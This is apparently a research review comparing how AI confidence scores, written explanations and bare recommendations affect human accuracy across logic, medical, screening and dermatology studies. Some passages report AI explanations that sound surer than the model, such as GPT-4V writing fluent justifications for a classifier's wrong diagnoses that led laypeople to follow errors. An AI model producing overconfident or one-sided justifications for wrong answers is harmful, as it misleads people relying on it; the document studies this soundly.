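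Readers can check an explanation of an LSAT answer against the question. Suppose a town argues that its new bus lane cut traffic, since traffic fell after the lane opened. The right answer, that a large factory closed in the same month, weakens the argument by giving another cause for the fall. If the AI instead picks the option that the lane cost more than planned, and explains that this "casts doubt on the project", a reader can go back to the argument and see that it was about traffic, not money. If the AI showed only "92%" beside the same wrong answer, the reader would have to find the flaw unaided. Cohen and colleagues also prompted ChatGPT-5 to explain in a sentence or two how each option related to the argument, which could help readers weigh the alternatives.

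The probabilities were much less useful. ChatGPT-5 generated them as text in reply to the same prompt, the researchers did not calibrate them, and wrong answers often got very high values. So the experiment compared an explanation that people could check with a score that poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. People might have done better with scores that were reliably lower on wrong answers. The quality of the explanation also mattered. Accuracy was 17 points lower with the expert explanations, which the researchers took from an earlier experiment that had adapted them from a commercial study guide.

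### Visual puzzles

The visual puzzles, from a collection called RAVEN, show a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver works out the grid's rules and picks the missing panel from eight options. Cohen and colleagues gave ten of these puzzles to each of 100 students, in five groups of 20. Students without any AI got 24.6% right. The other groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image areas that affected the answer, or a probability for each option. Their accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences among these four groups.

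Error recovery was 37.5% with probabilities and 16.2% with written explanations. Agreement with correct advice was 75.8% with probabilities and 84.2% with explanations. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, although neither recovery (*p* = .055) nor agreement (*p* = .210) differed significantly across the four AI groups.

The groups differed in their AI and their puzzles as well as in the display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, supplied the answers and explanations for one group, while DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle, supplied the answers and probabilities for another. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each AI would get six right and four wrong. The two groups therefore saw different errors, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot.

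Still, there are good reasons why the ranking of scores and explanations might differ between the two tasks. An explanation of a visual puzzle might state that the number of dots rises by one in each row. To check this, a reader has to turn the words back into shapes, count the dots, look for other rules about size, shade and position, and test them against eight options. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this translation takes extra mental effort, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both already in words. The probabilities were also more informative on the puzzles, because DCNet often spread its probability over several options, which showed people when no option was clearly the most likely. The students rated the probabilities clearer than the written explanations on the puzzles (4.42 against 3.50 on a five-point scale), but less clear on the logic questions (3.74 against 4.40).

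In an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and finally showed them either a written explanation or a heatmap. The students could change their answer after each step.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Own confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

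Seeing the answer made people more accurate but didn't change their confidence. Adding the explanation then raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that scores also raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy. An explanation that people can't easily check may work much like a high score.

A larger experiment, which had no score group, also fits this account. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from a table of facts whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's predictions either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays (*p* = .44), but people who saw an explanation followed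 the AI more often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Readers can check little about a forecast, because it can be wrong even when its explanation is accurate. For example, a student who studies ten hours a week, and will therefore probably pass, can still fail.

### A rule that used the probabilities better than people did

The 20 students who saw DCNet's probabilities could have made better use of them. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule, which they call selective automation, to the students' answers. The rule accepted DCNet's answer if its top option led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's.

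| | Students with probabilities | Selective automation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Error recovery | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The rule got 23 answers right that students had got wrong by rejecting DCNet's correct advice, and got five wrong that students had got right by correcting DCNet. The students could see the same probabilities that the rule used. Their main mistake was under-reliance, because they overruled DCNet when one answer had clearly the highest probability, although people often expect a score to help mostly against over-reliance.

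The researchers set the 10-point threshold before they looked at the students' results, so they did not tune it to produce this outcome. But the rule's accuracy rests on ten puzzles, four of which DCNet got wrong, and no new participants tried the rule. One confident error more or fewer would have changed the figures noticeably. The rule also takes some decisions away from the user, so it is a benchmark for how useful the probabilities were, not another way to display them. It would probably have worked badly on the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities and the rule would have accepted those answers.

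### Choosing vehicles with an explanation, a confidence label or both

Cohen and colleagues gave people either probabilities or an explanation, but not both. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, combined the two in one design to test whether a warning of low confidence would make people read an explanation more carefully.

In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of detection, how much each of these mattered in the mission, and route conditions such as rain. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

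For half the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each criterion. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, with bar charts of how it had calculated the values. Students could see the Recommender's mistakes in these charts. If it had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar. On every mission, 67 of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

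With the fuller explanation, students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and found the work less demanding than with the sparser display. Their accuracy improved because they accepted more of the right advice (*p* < .001). They didn't reject wrong advice any more often, even though they could have found the mistake in the chart. An explanation that people can check won't help them catch errors if they don't check it. Many students may have skimmed the explanation because they had a time limit and the aid was right three times out of four.

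The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they didn't make the explanation more useful for catching errors. The only borderline interaction was in how often students accepted correct advice (*p* = .05). The explanation helped slightly less with this when students also had the labels.

Students did use the labels, though. When advice was labeled "somewhat" confident, they took longer and accepted less of it. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they did not get significantly better at telling the two apart. The labels could add little by themselves because even the weaker one was a reason to follow the advice, as with the low scores in Zhang and colleagues' income task. Advice labeled "highly" confident was right 90% of the time and advice labeled "somewhat" confident 60%, and each label appeared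 on about half of the missions. A student with nothing else to go on would therefore have been right on 75% of missions by following all the advice, with or without the labels.

Tatasciore and colleagues point to the accuracy of low-confidence advice as a likely reason why their result differs from that of McGuirl and Sarter, whose pilots benefited from seeing an aid's changing confidence. In McGuirl and Sarter's flight simulator, the aid was right on only 25% of trials when its confidence was low, so pilots usually gained by doing the opposite of what it advised, as some reported doing. A low score is most useful when it marks advice that people should reject, which a "low" score of 60% does not do in a two-way choice.

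This experiment had no true score-only group. The researchers told students in training that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%, which explains the score, and students could test those figures against the feedback after each mission. The experiment also had no true opaque group, because even the sparser display showed how the Recommender weighted the criteria. The result is therefore discouraging for labels in general, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an unexplained percentage.

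### Medical students with percentages, explanations or both

An experiment in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing the three displays. A truly opaque group saw only a recommendation, such as "AI recommends medication B". A nearly score-only group saw the AI's top two options with percentages, such as 70% for medication B and 30% for medication A. Two further groups saw the same two formats with a paragraph of medical reasoning added.

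The participants were 257 medical students in China, who considered 15 patients each. GPT-4o supplied the advice and was right in 73.4% of cases. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help. For each patient, they spread 100 percentage points over five medications, once before seeing the advice and once after, and they earned more the closer they came to putting all the points on the right one. Accuracy in this experiment is the average share they gave to the right medication after seeing the advice.

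| | Answer alone | Percentages | Answer and explanation | Percentages and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 89.0% | 85.7% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 10.4% | 18.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Overall | 68.1% | 67.7% | 72.1% | 70.4% |

Confidence percentages without an explanation did not significantly change overall accuracy. Explanations significantly raised it, by 3.3 points across the two formats, but only because GPT-4o was right most of the time. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

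The first two groups had nearly equal totals, but there was a trade-off. Students who saw only percentages did worst of all four groups when GPT-4o was right, scoring 3.3 points below the opaque group, and best when it was wrong, scoring 7.8 points above that group. Going by the printed standard errors, both differences are larger than chance would usually produce.

Students could have produced this pattern without any judgment about the patient, so it does not by itself show protection against over-reliance. Suppose one student sees "70% B, 30% A" and copies it, while another sees only "B" and puts 95 points on it. The copier scores lower than the other student if B is right (70 against 95) and higher if A is right (30 against at most 5). To find out whether percentages improve decisions, one would have to look at which medication each student ranked first.

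Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make explanations more dangerous. When GPT-4o was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the groups with percentages and by 3.1 points in the groups without. But students who had both were still more accurate (11.6%) than students who had only an explanation (7.3%). Accuracy fell further in the groups with percentages because it started higher. The 3.5-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the explanation removed most of whatever accuracy the percentages had added.

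Explanations did the most harm to students who had the right medication in mind before they saw a wrong recommendation. At the end, these students still gave the right option 35.7% without an explanation, but 21.3% with one. The LSAT result may have differed, again, because the argument itself contains everything a reader needs to expose a bad explanation. To spot a bad prescription, a student needs medical knowledge that isn't on the screen, and GPT-4o's reasoning can be just as fluent when its recommendation is wrong.

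### Clinicians reading breast scans

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports a study of 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. They classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant, with help from an AI that had reached 81% accuracy in testing. Everyone used the same displays in the same order, for ten images each. After a round without AI, they saw the AI's answer alone, then the answer with a percentage for each diagnosis. The next display also marked the tumour's location, and the last marked regions of high and low confidence within the image.

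One of the experiment's displays gave only the AI's answer, and another came close to adding only a confidence score. With the answer alone, the clinicians were right on about 74% of images. Adding percentages changed their accuracy by only half a point (*p* = .835), although they rated the AI as less accurate when they saw the percentages (*p* = .011). When the display also marked the tumour's location, the clinicians' accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with the answer alone (*p* = .005). With the confidence regions, it was 6.8 points lower (*p* = .009), and decisions took longer.

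On these figures, the score alone did better than the score with an explanation. This result is hard to trust because the clinicians saw the displays in a fixed order, with the most detailed last. They may have been tired by then, or the later images may have been harder, and either could have made the detailed displays look worse. Every display with an explanation also contained percentages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of marking the location.

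In a companion paper on the same clinicians, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) grouped decisions by the AI's score, counting scores below 90% as low. Compared with a display without a score, low scores reduced trust (*p* = .023) and agreement (*p* = .005) and lengthened decisions (*p* = .009). High scores did not significantly increase trust (*p* = .169), although the abstract reports a substantial increase. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse with income predictions, where high scores had most of the effect. Experts may more readily act on a warning than people guessing strangers' incomes, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

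The companion paper claims that high scores led to over-reliance and made diagnoses less accurate, but the numbers behind this claim look mixed up. It reports a significant drop in accuracy of 1.5 points for high scores (*p* = .020) and a nonsignificant drop of 8.7 points for low scores (*p* = .675). For both to be correct, the margin of error for low scores would have to be about 30 times as wide as the one for high scores. If the *p*-values were swapped, the margins would be almost equal. The significant drop would then be for low scores, which one would expect if those were the harder images, and the evidence for over-reliance would disappear. If the two drops were swapped instead, high scores would be associated with a large loss of accuracy. Until someone corrects the table, it can't support the claim.

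### Planning meals for people with diabetes

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports the most favourable result for a score in these comparisons. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six additions, including a written explanation, a visual explanation or the AI's confidence level. Accuracy rose significantly among the 18 people who saw confidence levels (*p* = .004).

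That display also showed an estimate of the user's own confidence, so it was not score-only. Someone who sees "AI 80%, you 55%" gets a direct hint about whose answer to keep, which a score for the AI alone doesn't provide. The results for explanations are contradictory. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues credit written explanations with better decisions, but in their results they list visual explanations both among the displays that raised accuracy and among those that did not. They also tested for improvement within each group, and a significant rise in one group of 18 alongside a non-significant rise in another doesn't show that the first display was better.

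### The comparisons side by side

Only one study in the table, the meal-planning experiment, found that a score or confidence label significantly changed accuracy. Explanations had larger effects, but not always good ones. In Schmidt and colleagues' film-review experiment, for example, highlighted words reduced accuracy.

| Study and task | True opaque and score-only displays? | Effect of the score | Effect of the explanation |
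|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Opaque: yes. Score-only: nearly, with a probability for every option | Accuracy 47.0%, against 48.5% with the answer alone. Not significant | Accuracy 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanation. **Significantly higher** than with the answer alone or probabilities |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Opaque: yes. Score-only: nearly, with a probability for every option | Highest accuracy (60.5%) and error recovery (37.5%). Not significant | Error recovery 16.2% with written explanations. Not significant |
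| Tatasciore and colleagues, vehicle choice | Neither | No significant overall effect | **Significantly more** right advice accepted. No significant change in rejecting wrong advice |
| Khanna and colleagues, prescriptions | Opaque: yes. Score-only: nearly, with percentages for the top two options | Accuracy 67.7%, against 68.1% with the answer alone. Not significant | **Significant** gain of 6.3 points when the AI was right and **significant** loss of 4.9 points when it was wrong |
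| Rezaeian and colleagues, breast scans | Opaque: yes. Score-only: nearly, with a percentage for every diagnosis | Accuracy up 0.5 points on the answer alone. Not significant | With location and percentages, accuracy **significantly lower** than with the answer alone, by 7.3 points |
| Chen and colleagues, meal planning | Opaque: yes, as an earlier stage. Score-only: no, because users also saw their own estimated confidence | **Significant** rise in accuracy within the group | Contradictory results |

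## Is an explanation, or no information at all, a safer choice?

A designer who distrusts bare scores can add an explanation of the answer or show the answer alone. Experiments disagree on which is better. People who screened funding applications made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendations alone, and adding written reasons didn't improve their decisions further. When laypeople judged skin lesions, written reasons helped them more on average than a score did, but also hurt them more when the AI was wrong.

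### Screening applications for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 applications to its 2024 health equity competition. Of these people, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 came from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates.

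The screeners passed or failed each application on five criteria. Three were objective and covered whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the competition's question and used technology. The other two required judgment, such as whether the project was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions. They had either no AI recommendations, GPT-4's pass or fail recommendation on each criterion without reasons (an opaque display), or the same recommendations with GPT-4's written reasons.

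| Agreement with GPT-4 | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The reasons had the most effect when GPT-4 recommended failing an application on a subjective criterion. Screeners who saw the reasons followed that recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. Screeners can check the application for a prototype themselves, but nothing in it settles whether the project deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent argument can more easily sway them on that question.

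Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the team's latest paper as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, while reasons increased compliance without improving decisions. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more projects that an expert panel would have advanced. The team's conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners, but reasons brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. The two papers therefore disagree on whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, but both found that adding reasons did not improve decisions.

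"Better" here means closer to the judgment of the four experts who, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), supplied the benchmark. Nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28 of the 48 applications, so the extra wrong rejections may come from a few projects, no matter how many people screened each one.

The screeners also had little time. GPT-4's reasons ran to about 200 words per criterion, or roughly 1,000 words for all five, which would take about four minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for the whole application, so few screeners can have checked much of what they read. Screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it failed a project on objective criteria, particularly if they saw its reasons, but they may have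 clicked more because they already had doubts.

The experiment had no group that saw only scores, although GPT-4 had produced the scores needed for one. It gave each application a percentage chance of meeting each criterion, and the researchers turned anything below 75% into a "fail". According to Lane and colleagues' description of the displays, screeners saw the verdict but not the percentage, so a project that just missed the threshold looked the same as one that scored far below it.

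### Diagnosing skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. For each of 12 photographs, the laypeople decided whether a mark on the skin was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An image classifier advised them and was right on ten of the 12.

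Each participant saw one of four displays. The basic one gave the classifier's prediction and its confidence, so it was a score-only display, although some press accounts describe it as showing only the AI's answer. The second highlighted the areas of the photograph that contributed to the prediction. The third showed similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and the fourth gave written reasons from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can read images. The table shows how much laypeople's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help.

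| | Prediction and score | Highlighted areas | Similar photographs | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation made laypeople follow the AI more than the score did, whether the AI was right or wrong, and written reasons had the largest effect in both cases. Written reasons also gave the best overall results, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

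How accurate does an AI have to be for this trade to pay? Compared with the score, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the reasons raise average accuracy when

$$4.8a > 6.5(1-a)$$

which means when *a* is above about 58%. This assumes that people would respond to the reasons in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. It also counts all mistakes equally. With the study's AI, which was right 83% of the time, the score would come out ahead only if following wrong advice cost more than about 3.7 times as much as rejecting right advice. In cancer screening it easily might, if the wrong advice is that a melanoma is harmless.

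The extra harm from written reasons is also somewhat uncertain, because each person saw only two wrong predictions and the difference from the basic display was significant by a modest margin (*p* = .035).

The way the researchers produced the explanations helps to explain the harm. The classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a warning sign of melanoma. It rarely invented features, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. A layperson could see the asymmetry in the photograph but might not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), adds that laypeople found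 vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, and without help their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the prediction and score together raised this by 25.8 percentage points and written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. The written reasons did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

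Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors. Part of this resistance may reflect the physicians' low starting accuracy. They were right 11.5% of the time unaided, so bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, while the laypeople started from almost 70%. The two groups also did different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference between them to medical training.

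### Explanations that sound surer than the model

A written explanation can influence people's confidence even if it contains no number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities, and called the difference the calibration gap. If a model's confidence in a set of answers is 60% and readers' confidence is 80%, the gap is 20 points. They also compared how well people's estimates and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and called this difference the discrimination gap.

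With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't make the answers more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, with uncertain language for low-confidence answers, people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely. This suggests that some of the harm from explanations comes from their tone, since default explanations sound much the same whether the model's confidence is high or low. The study measured what people believed about the answers, not whether they went on to use them. It also tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently.

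### When the screen shows no confidence

People who see neither a score nor an explanation still form an idea of how sure the AI is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) found that when an AI states no confidence, people infer it from how fast the AI responds and how competent it seems. These can be poor clues. The speed of a chatbot's reply depends partly on its length and on how busy the servers are, and a model that writes well about everything will seem competent even on subjects where it is often wrong. If "Genuine" appears instantly, the insurance clerk may take it as a confident verdict, though the software would have judged a doubtful claim just as quickly.

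Seeing an answer on its own can also make people overconfident in themselves. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, seeing only a language model's answer raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, although adding a confidence score made the overconfidence worse.

AI advice may even stop people from admitting that they don't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by the psychologist Valerio Capraro and colleagues, who asked people about small details in films. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. Across the experiments, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. These figures don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose six questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. They also didn't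 compare AI answers with and without confidence scores, so a score might have helped or made things worse.

### A market with good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better knowing nothing about an AI than knowing one incomplete fact, as they should if partial information is always the worst choice. In a simulated market, 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they learned afterwards whether the result was right.

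The researchers set good systems to be right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw whether each system's accuracy in testing was high or low. It was high for every good system, but also for a third of the bad ones because the test had missed flaws in their training data, so only a low figure was conclusive.

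Bayes' rule gives the size of that doubt. With *g* good systems and *b* bad ones, the chance that a system with a high figure is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{high figure}) = \frac{g}{g + b/3}$$

This chance is 7/8 with three bad systems, 4/6 with six, and 1/4 with nine. The first two rows of the table show how often a chosen system would be right, given these chances. The last row converts participants' earnings into right decisions.

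| | 3 bad systems | 6 bad systems | 9 bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| System picked at random is right | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| System with a high figure is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Extra right decisions per ten with partial disclosure | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Partial disclosure clearly beat no disclosure when three or six systems were bad. Participants picked better systems when they delegated, though they didn't delegate more often. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so the best policy in that market was to ignore all the AI systems, even those with high figures. Participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

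Thirty of the 330 people got full disclosure in the market with nine bad systems. They also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They made about three more correct decisions in ten than people with no disclosure. Yet they delegated only 58% of the time, even though the good system was right far more often than they could expect to be on their own. The researchers tested full disclosure only in this worst market, so the experiment can't show how much it would add to partial disclosure in better ones.

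These figures described whole systems, whereas a confidence score describes one answer. Participants also had a tutorial on what accuracy meant, so they had more explanation than an unexplained score of 87% provides. Even so, they used the incomplete figure sensibly as long as most of the systems shown with it were as good as it suggested, which is evidence against any general rule that incomplete information is worse than none.

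### Can the reader check the explanation?

In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos, who studies over-reliance, describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the AI was hard because people had to either do the reading task themselves or work through the summary and explanation, which took about as much effort. They accepted the AI's decision. Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself.

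The LSAT explanations in Cohen and colleagues' experiment met this condition. The laypeople looking at moles and the medical students choosing prescriptions could not check the reasons from what was on the screen. The MIT Solve screeners could have checked some of GPT-4's reasons, but two and a half minutes was hardly enough time to do so.

When users can't check an explanation, it mainly pushes them towards the AI's answer. This raises accuracy if the AI is usually right and users would otherwise reject too much of its advice, as the laypeople in the skin study did. They were 75.8% accurate with the AI's help, but would have reached 83.3% by copying its answers. The push is harmful if users would have caught the AI's errors themselves, or if following a wrong answer has much worse consequences than ignoring a right one. In those cases, a display without an explanation is safer, provided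 that users have some basis for their own judgment.

Designers can also make an explanation easier to test by including the case against the answer. In a study of false trust in language models, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared one-sided explanations with arguments both for and against the model's answer. One-sided explanations, including the model's own reasoning traces, made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Only the two-sided version made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers who don't know the subject may struggle to find flaws in a one-sided argument, but with both sides they can at least see which points are in dispute.

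## Why might a number without context mislead?

A confidence score can mislead because it is wrong, but even an accurate one might mislead. People may misread its scale or disagree about what the percentage refers to. They may take a middling score as a sign of failure, or give a high one too little weight. They may also have no way to combine the number with what they already know. The support for these five reasons ranges from a guess about one experiment to a mathematical proof.

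### A scale that starts at guessing

In Schmidt and colleagues' film-review experiment, a score of 0% meant that the AI was guessing. A guess between "positive" and "negative" is right half the time, so 0% on the screen stood for a 50% chance of being right. The simplest scale that runs from guessing at 0% to certainty at 100% is

$$s = 2p - 1$$

where *p* is the chance that the AI is right and *s* is the score on the screen. The paper doesn't state its formula, but if it was this one, the scores worked as follows:

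| Chance that the AI is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The AI would be right on 70% of reviews with a score of 40%, but someone who took that score as its chance of being right would conclude that the verdict was probably wrong and choose the other one. Any score below 50% could lead to the same mistake, which on this scale means any chance of being right below 75%. Even the average score would look unimpressive. If its scores were well calibrated, an AI that was right 80% of the time, like this one, would average only 60%.

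If people misread the scale this way, they should reject too many right answers, as Schmidt and colleagues' participants did. They should also reject more wrong answers, which usually come with lower scores, but the participants barely did that. The scale can therefore explain at most half of the result. Showing people the same verdicts on both scales would test the idea directly, but none of the experiments covered so far has done this.

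Other displays can also leave users unsure how to read the scale. On a question with five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, so a score of 40% is twice as good as guessing. Some tools also show the probability of an event instead of the probability that the AI's answer is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that gave radiologists the probability that a chest X-ray showed a particular abnormality. A score of 3% from that tool means the abnormality is very unlikely, whereas 3% beside the insurance clerk's "Genuine" would mean that the software was almost certainly wrong.

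### One percentage, several meanings

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about mock-ups of replies with confidence labels or percentages. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the reply was right, others as the share of the reply that was right, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had checked its answer. Several switched between conflicting meanings during the interview.

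How people interpret the number affects how they check the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives ten tips on growing tomatoes and shows "85%". A gardener who thinks this is the share of correct tips will look for the one or two bad ones. A gardener who thinks it measures agreement with a source will want to know whether the source is reliable, and one who thinks the AI has already checked everything won't look any further. Warren and colleagues point out that this last interpretation could lead to over-reliance, though they inferred this from what people said and did not observe anyone checking an answer.

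The interviews also can't show how common each reading is. The researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, but asked them how they checked its answers, not what they thought confidence meant. Most (79%) said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer.

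The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct in some screenshots and wrong in others. Each screenshot had either a percentage ("85%" or "30%"), a label of high or low confidence, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

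On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 when the chatbot showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, averaged over percentages, labels and sentences. If people had read 85% and 30% as the chances that the answer was right, they should have reached opposite conclusions about it. The small difference could be due to people interpreting the numbers differently, or to the task, which involved no decision and gave them little reason to think about the number. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought the number meant, so the results can't separate these explanations. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than labels (*p* = .033) but not significantly lower than a screenshot with no indicator.

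Once the participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the answer's correctness had a very large one. An estimate of whether an answer is right adds little once people know the truth. Outside an experiment, though, people usually have to act before they know it, so confidence scores may still matter.

Confidence did affect how far trust fell after the truth came out. The average drop was 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident mistake especially harshly. The drop may also have been larger partly because high confidence had made people more trusting to begin with.

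### The "insecure overachiever"

Schmidt and colleagues call what may have gone wrong in their experiment the "insecure overachiever" syndrome. The AI was usually right, but it displayed its uncertainty, and people may have trusted it less as a result. The label "positive" looks like a firm verdict on its own, but a middling score beside it can make it look as if the AI has failed on this review. If so, we would expect people to reject more answers with middling scores, even where the AI is more accurate than they are.

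The experiment didn't separately test this interpretation of its result. Clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study and students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study followed the AI less when it showed uncertainty, which partly supports the interpretation. Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't support it, because lower scores had little effect on participants.

Middling scores can also do harm when people take them seriously. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes without. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five senior specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

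The average combined two opposite effects. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was nearly certain that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the scale. The AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own, so they had not dismissed it. The AI's help also did harm in cases where, without it, radiologists had been confident that nothing was wrong. An uncertain prediction may have made them doubt sound judgments. In the "insecure overachiever" account, people reject a good answer because the AI seems unsure, but these radiologists seem to have given an unsure AI too much weight.

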